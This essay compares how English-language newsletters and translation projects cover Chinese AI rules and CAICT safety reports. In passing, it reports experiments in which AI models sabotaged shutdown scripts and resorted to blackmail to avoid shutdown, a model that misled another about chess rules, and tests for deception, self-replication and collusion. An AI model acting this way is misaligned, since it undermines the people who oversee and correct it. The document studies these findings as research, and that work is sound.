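The rules on humanlike AI services were the other major AI regulation of the year, and the draft reached English readers much faster than the ethics measures did. The CAC released it on December 27, 2025. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explained its main points, including the exemption for products aimed at users overseas. China Law Translate had a free full translation by January 2026. The commercial service China Law & Practice listed the draft on January 16, but only subscribers could read more than a one-line summary in *Tentative Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic Interaction Services Using Artificial Intelligence* (Mok, 2026).

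The quickest English account of the final version of April 10 was a news story in the state newspaper China Daily. In *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, Jiang (2026) reported that the rules apply to services offering continuous emotional interaction. It is unclear whether China Law Translate, which translated the draft, has also translated the final text. Without that translation, readers can use the January one to learn what the CAC proposed, but not what companies must now do.

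In mid-2026, besides the ethics draft, CSET translated a national standard on the safety and security of generative AI services, a government plan to make more data available to industry, and a list of 67 technologies that the government wants to bring to market. Such standards and industrial plans get less attention than new laws, and CSET is often the only one of the six projects to translate them in full.

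DigiChina, by contrast, seems to have moved from translation towards analysis. Its newsletter led with a translated regulation in April 2023. From 2024 to May 2025, the newsletter announced two pieces on data policy, an article on China's new AI safety institute and a forum in which eight specialists discussed Xi's remarks to the Politburo on AI. In June 2026, the newest work on the project's homepage included a study of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a guide to how Chinese writers use the term "agentic AI". DigiChina still describes itself as translating and analysing Chinese sources, and it may have published translations without announcing them. But its homepage had no translation of a 2026 AI rule, so readers looking for those rules in English would do better to start with China Law Translate or CSET.

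## How ChinAI and Concordia AI cover Chinese AI safety reports

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, regularly tests Chinese AI models and publishes long reports on AI safety. None of this work is law, and the projects that translate whole texts have mostly not translated it. In June 2026, Interpret: China still had only CAICT's 2022 white paper, and neither DigiChina nor CSET appears to have translated the two reports compared here. The closest document in CSET's AGORA database is the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, which comes from a different body, TC260. The main English sources on CAICT's recent safety work have been two newsletters, ChinAI and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

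### Two CAICT reports that are easy to confuse

CAICT released a report on AI safety on November 24, 2025, and another on AI safety governance in January 2026. Jeffrey Ding covered the January report first in his newsletter, ChinAI. He discussed half of it in issue 343, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, and left the rest for issue 344. In March he went back to the November report for issue 351, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, because CAICT's announcement of new tests had too little detail to fill an issue.

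Concordia AI summarised the November report in issue 24, so this is a different document from the one in ChinAI's issues 343 and 344. It is almost certainly the same report as the one in issue 351. Concordia counts 58 pages and Ding 40, but everything else matches, including the month, the companies and the ratings of 15 coding models: one "controllable", three low-risk, nine medium-risk and two high-risk.

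| Subject | Concordia AI, issue 24 | ChinAI, issue 351 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 15, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu | Nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu, two from DeepSeek |
| Test results chosen | Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts | Harmful output from one unnamed reasoning model rose 200% under attack |
| Loss of control | Medium-to-low priority for CAICT | Not in the takeaways |
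| Gap noticed | Nothing on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse | Most results are anonymous |

Concordia explains why CAICT gives loss of control a "medium-to-low" priority. CAICT ranks risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots get medium priority because they are common but less severe. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence scores very high on severity but low on likelihood and technological maturity, and CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it. The ranking is about what to work on first, but a reader who saw only "medium-to-low" could think CAICT considers the danger small.

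Ding's takeaways in issue 351 do not mention that CAICT discussed loss of control. He chose more concrete findings, such as a harmless-looking prompt about paths in a tree that sent DeepSeek's R1 model into endless reasoning. He wrote that he had got through only half of the PDF, so the omission is weak evidence of how important he thinks loss of control is.

Coverage of the January report has a similar gap. Ding worked from a slide version and quoted "value alignment lapses", meaning that a model stops following human values, as one of the "unknown risks". In the full Chinese text, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT follows that phrase in the same sentence with 技术失控, loss of control over the technology. CAICT then cites experiments in which OpenAI's o3 got around or sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84 percent of runs of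 a scenario in which it faced shutdown.

Ding mentions neither experiment in his takeaways. He highlighted a chess game in which DeepSeek persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed and won with illegal moves. That game isn't in the full text, so CAICT's slides probably explain part of the difference. The full text broadly supports Concordia's reading of CAICT's priorities. Its chapter on current challenges briefly mentions research on superintelligence and cites an October 2025 statement by scientists on the risks. The prospect of self-aware AI comes up only in a closing passage on the distant future, while the list for the short and medium term starts with fake content.

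In February 2026, CAICT expanded its coverage of these risks in a new version of its safety benchmark, the set of tests it runs on Chinese models. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the update added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia also noted that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these, and that CAICT had not made clear when it would test the rest.

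In ChinAI issue 343, Ding complained that the benchmark had shrunk from a 2024 version that tested for things like "appeal for power" to one that reported results only on hallucinations. He corrected himself in issue 351 because he had missed the coding tests. Concordia's account of 2025 matches his correction.

The 2026 results in the two newsletters are about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer or phone. Concordia reported that in the first quarter, agents running on devices seldom produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe tasks. Ding's July preview of the second-quarter results, in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, described a similar pattern, with content mostly under control but harmful behaviour frequent in other areas. Neither summary includes a score for loss of control.

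The November ranking is best treated as CAICT's view at the end of 2025. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American AI safety institute. According to a September headline in Concordia AI's newsletter, China's AI regulator had flagged the same risk.

### What *anquan* does to a sentence

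In English, security usually means protection from attackers, while safety means protection from accidents and harmful behaviour. A sentence in the preface to CAICT's January report uses *anquan* (安全), which covers both, three times:

> 人工智能安全相较于传统网络安全、数据安全，风险载体愈发复杂多样

The second and third uses are easy to translate, because "network security" and "data security" are standard English terms, but the first is harder. If a translator writes "Compared with traditional network security and data security, AI security involves more complex and varied sources of risk", the sentence presents AI security as a third branch of computer security, and an English reader will expect a report about hackers and stolen data. If the translator writes "AI safety" instead, CAICT seems to be setting AI apart from those older fields, and the reader will expect a report about what models might do on their own.

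In the report, CAICT describes models that resist being shut down, and shortly afterwards warns that Ollama, a program for running AI models, leaves a port open to intruders by default.

Chinese also has no short way to express a change from "safety" to "security". When CAICT reports that Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, it prints the new name in English. The two names would have been identical in Chinese.

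Ding usually writes "safety/security", which is clumsy, especially in a title, but warns readers of the ambiguity. Concordia mostly writes "safety" and switches to "security" for subjects such as the coding tests, though its *2024 in Review* also used "safety/security". "Safety" reads better and suits an audience interested in advanced AI, but it can make CAICT look more like a Western AI safety group than it is. Even Ng, who works at Concordia, points out that official study materials class AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside cybersecurity and natural disasters.

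The translation of *anquan* varies in official English titles. TC260 chose "Safety" for its governance framework. The bilingual text of the company commitments that CAICT led, in Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), translates the single word *anquan* as "Security and Safety". Ding's double term is the less risky choice for a document as broad as CAICT's.

### ChinAI's choices and the case for human translation

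ChinAI depends on what one scholar, Ding, reads. For round-up issues, he scans his usual sources for articles from the previous week or so and adds a line on who publishes each one. The July round-up included CAICT's agent tests alongside articles on companion robots and the price of a chatbot subscription. When readers vote on the next translation, paying subscribers' votes count more. CAICT's governance report won its vote "overwhelmingly", although Ding had hoped for an article about people who resist AI.

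A feature issue of ChinAI gives Ding's takeaways, a link to the translation and four reading recommendations. His comments are often more useful than the summary. For example, when CAICT warned that users could install KawaiiGPT, a chatbot for hackers, in under five minutes, Ding added an outside analysis that found such tools technically underwhelming. He admits that he doesn't keep up with all the news on AI governance, which is a drawback for readers trying to follow CAICT systematically. Coverage depends on the vote and on his time, so a report may get half an issue or none.

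In early 2024, Ding published *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, a ChinAI issue featuring an essay by a professional translator. She compared AI to McDonald's with ready meals and cooking machines added, which is cheap and good enough for many people but doesn't put every chef out of work. She expected the best human translators to become a luxury service, and others to combine translation with different skills. Ding likened ChinAI to the soup noodles at a small shop that the locals swear by.

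The essay's best evidence was a sentence about bilingual children that Google Translate and ChatGPT both mistranslated into Chinese. Researchers had written that there was "limited evidence" of slower speech development, meaning too little to support the conclusion. The Chinese versions meant that there was evidence, with some limits.

Those systems are now more than two years old, and today's leading models would probably get the sentence right. But poor machine translations still circulate. Taibo's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology releases Research Report* (2026), an English page on the January report that reads like machine output, uses "Security" in its headline and "safety" in its text. It also renders part of CAICT's subtitle as the "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Industry", which wrongly suggests that AI governance is itself an industry, when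 CAICT meant a framework for industry to use.

That page doesn't show what the best current systems can do, and the human translators at CSIS and DigiChina have made mistakes too. The chef comparison is therefore a weaker defence of human wording than it was in 2024. It is a better defence of the rest of the work, since someone still had to find the CAICT report and check it against other sources. Ding also noticed that CAICT had written "Chinese chess" for what was apparently a game of ordinary chess, an error that a faithful translation would have repeated.

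### Concordia AI's briefs and yearly reports

Each issue of Concordia's newsletter starts with key takeaways. Most items then have a paragraph of background, a summary and a section headed "Implications", which is the most valuable part for a newcomer. In issue 24, for example, Concordia's staff called CAICT's silence on chemical, biological and nuclear misuse "surprising", since the think tank's president had publicly stressed those risks. The items link to the Chinese sources, but a reader who doesn't know Chinese can't use them to check whether "medium-low priority" is a fair rendering of CAICT's position.

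The *State of AI Safety in China* reports cover the same ground over a longer period. The first came out shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, shared it with people there. Concordia later briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including CSIS. The series focuses on "frontier" risks, which come from the most capable general-purpose models, and isn't meant to cover everything China calls *anquan*. The 2026 edition appeared on July 14 with an interactive website.

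Concordia also counts Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. It found 57 in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That is a rise of nearly 60 percent, though two months are weak evidence of a trend. The research groups are concentrated in universities, and EconoTimes noted that general donation figures don't show how much money reaches independent researchers.

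### Reporting on a field it works in

Besides reporting on Chinese AI safety, Concordia worked with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, to publish a framework in July 2025 for managing the risks of advanced AI. A technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied the framework to current models and included tests for self-replication and for collusion between AI systems.

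Later that year Concordia AI launched a platform that tests models from many companies and turns the results into risk indices. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* gives the early findings. Over the previous year, the highest recorded index had risen 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. By August, after an update to the platform, it was reporting that the indices had risen severalfold.

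CAICT's ranking sets priorities for governance, while Concordia's index scores models in tests, so the two don't contradict each other. But Concordia had itself worked on the risk that CAICT ranked low, which may be one reason Concordia included the ranking in its key takeaways and Ding didn't mention it in his.

These activities give Concordia access that an outside translator would struggle to get. Its safety forum at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai brought together the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. In October, a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026). People who regularly meet officials and developers can often tell a routine document from an unusual one, which improves the "Implications" sections.

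The same ties could make Concordia reluctant to criticise its partners. Issue 26 reported that Zhou would chair TC260's new working group on AI safety, and quoted his call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Concordia had worked with his laboratory on a framework for those risks. The issue also praised CAICT's new benchmark as the most comprehensive overhaul so far. CAICT runs that benchmark through China's AI Industry Alliance, and Tse sits on the alliance's safety committee. The issue mentioned neither of Concordia's connections, though both are public. Concordia does list its recent events and research at the end of issues, which helps readers see such ties in other cases.

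A newer complication is that Concordia has accepted payment from a company its newsletter covers. In November 2026 it published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a safety evaluation commissioned by DeepSeek. According to the report, Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome. These protections are sensible, but they don't extend to the newsletter, which had covered DeepSeek's safety work in October. Nothing in that timing suggests that payment influenced the coverage, but future items on DeepSeek should mention the contract.

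Concordia's briefs sometimes include unflattering details. Issue 24 described an ambitious report from the World Internet Conference but noted that the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. The greater risk is that a newsletter about AI safety naturally collects new frameworks, benchmarks and warnings, and issue after issue of these can make safety look more central to Chinese AI than it is.

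The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, or 3.6 percent. Only nine models had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), though companies may have run private tests. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of safety commitments that CAICT organised. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on a visit to the conference in Shanghai, concluded that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that regulators still care most about information security and controlling content.
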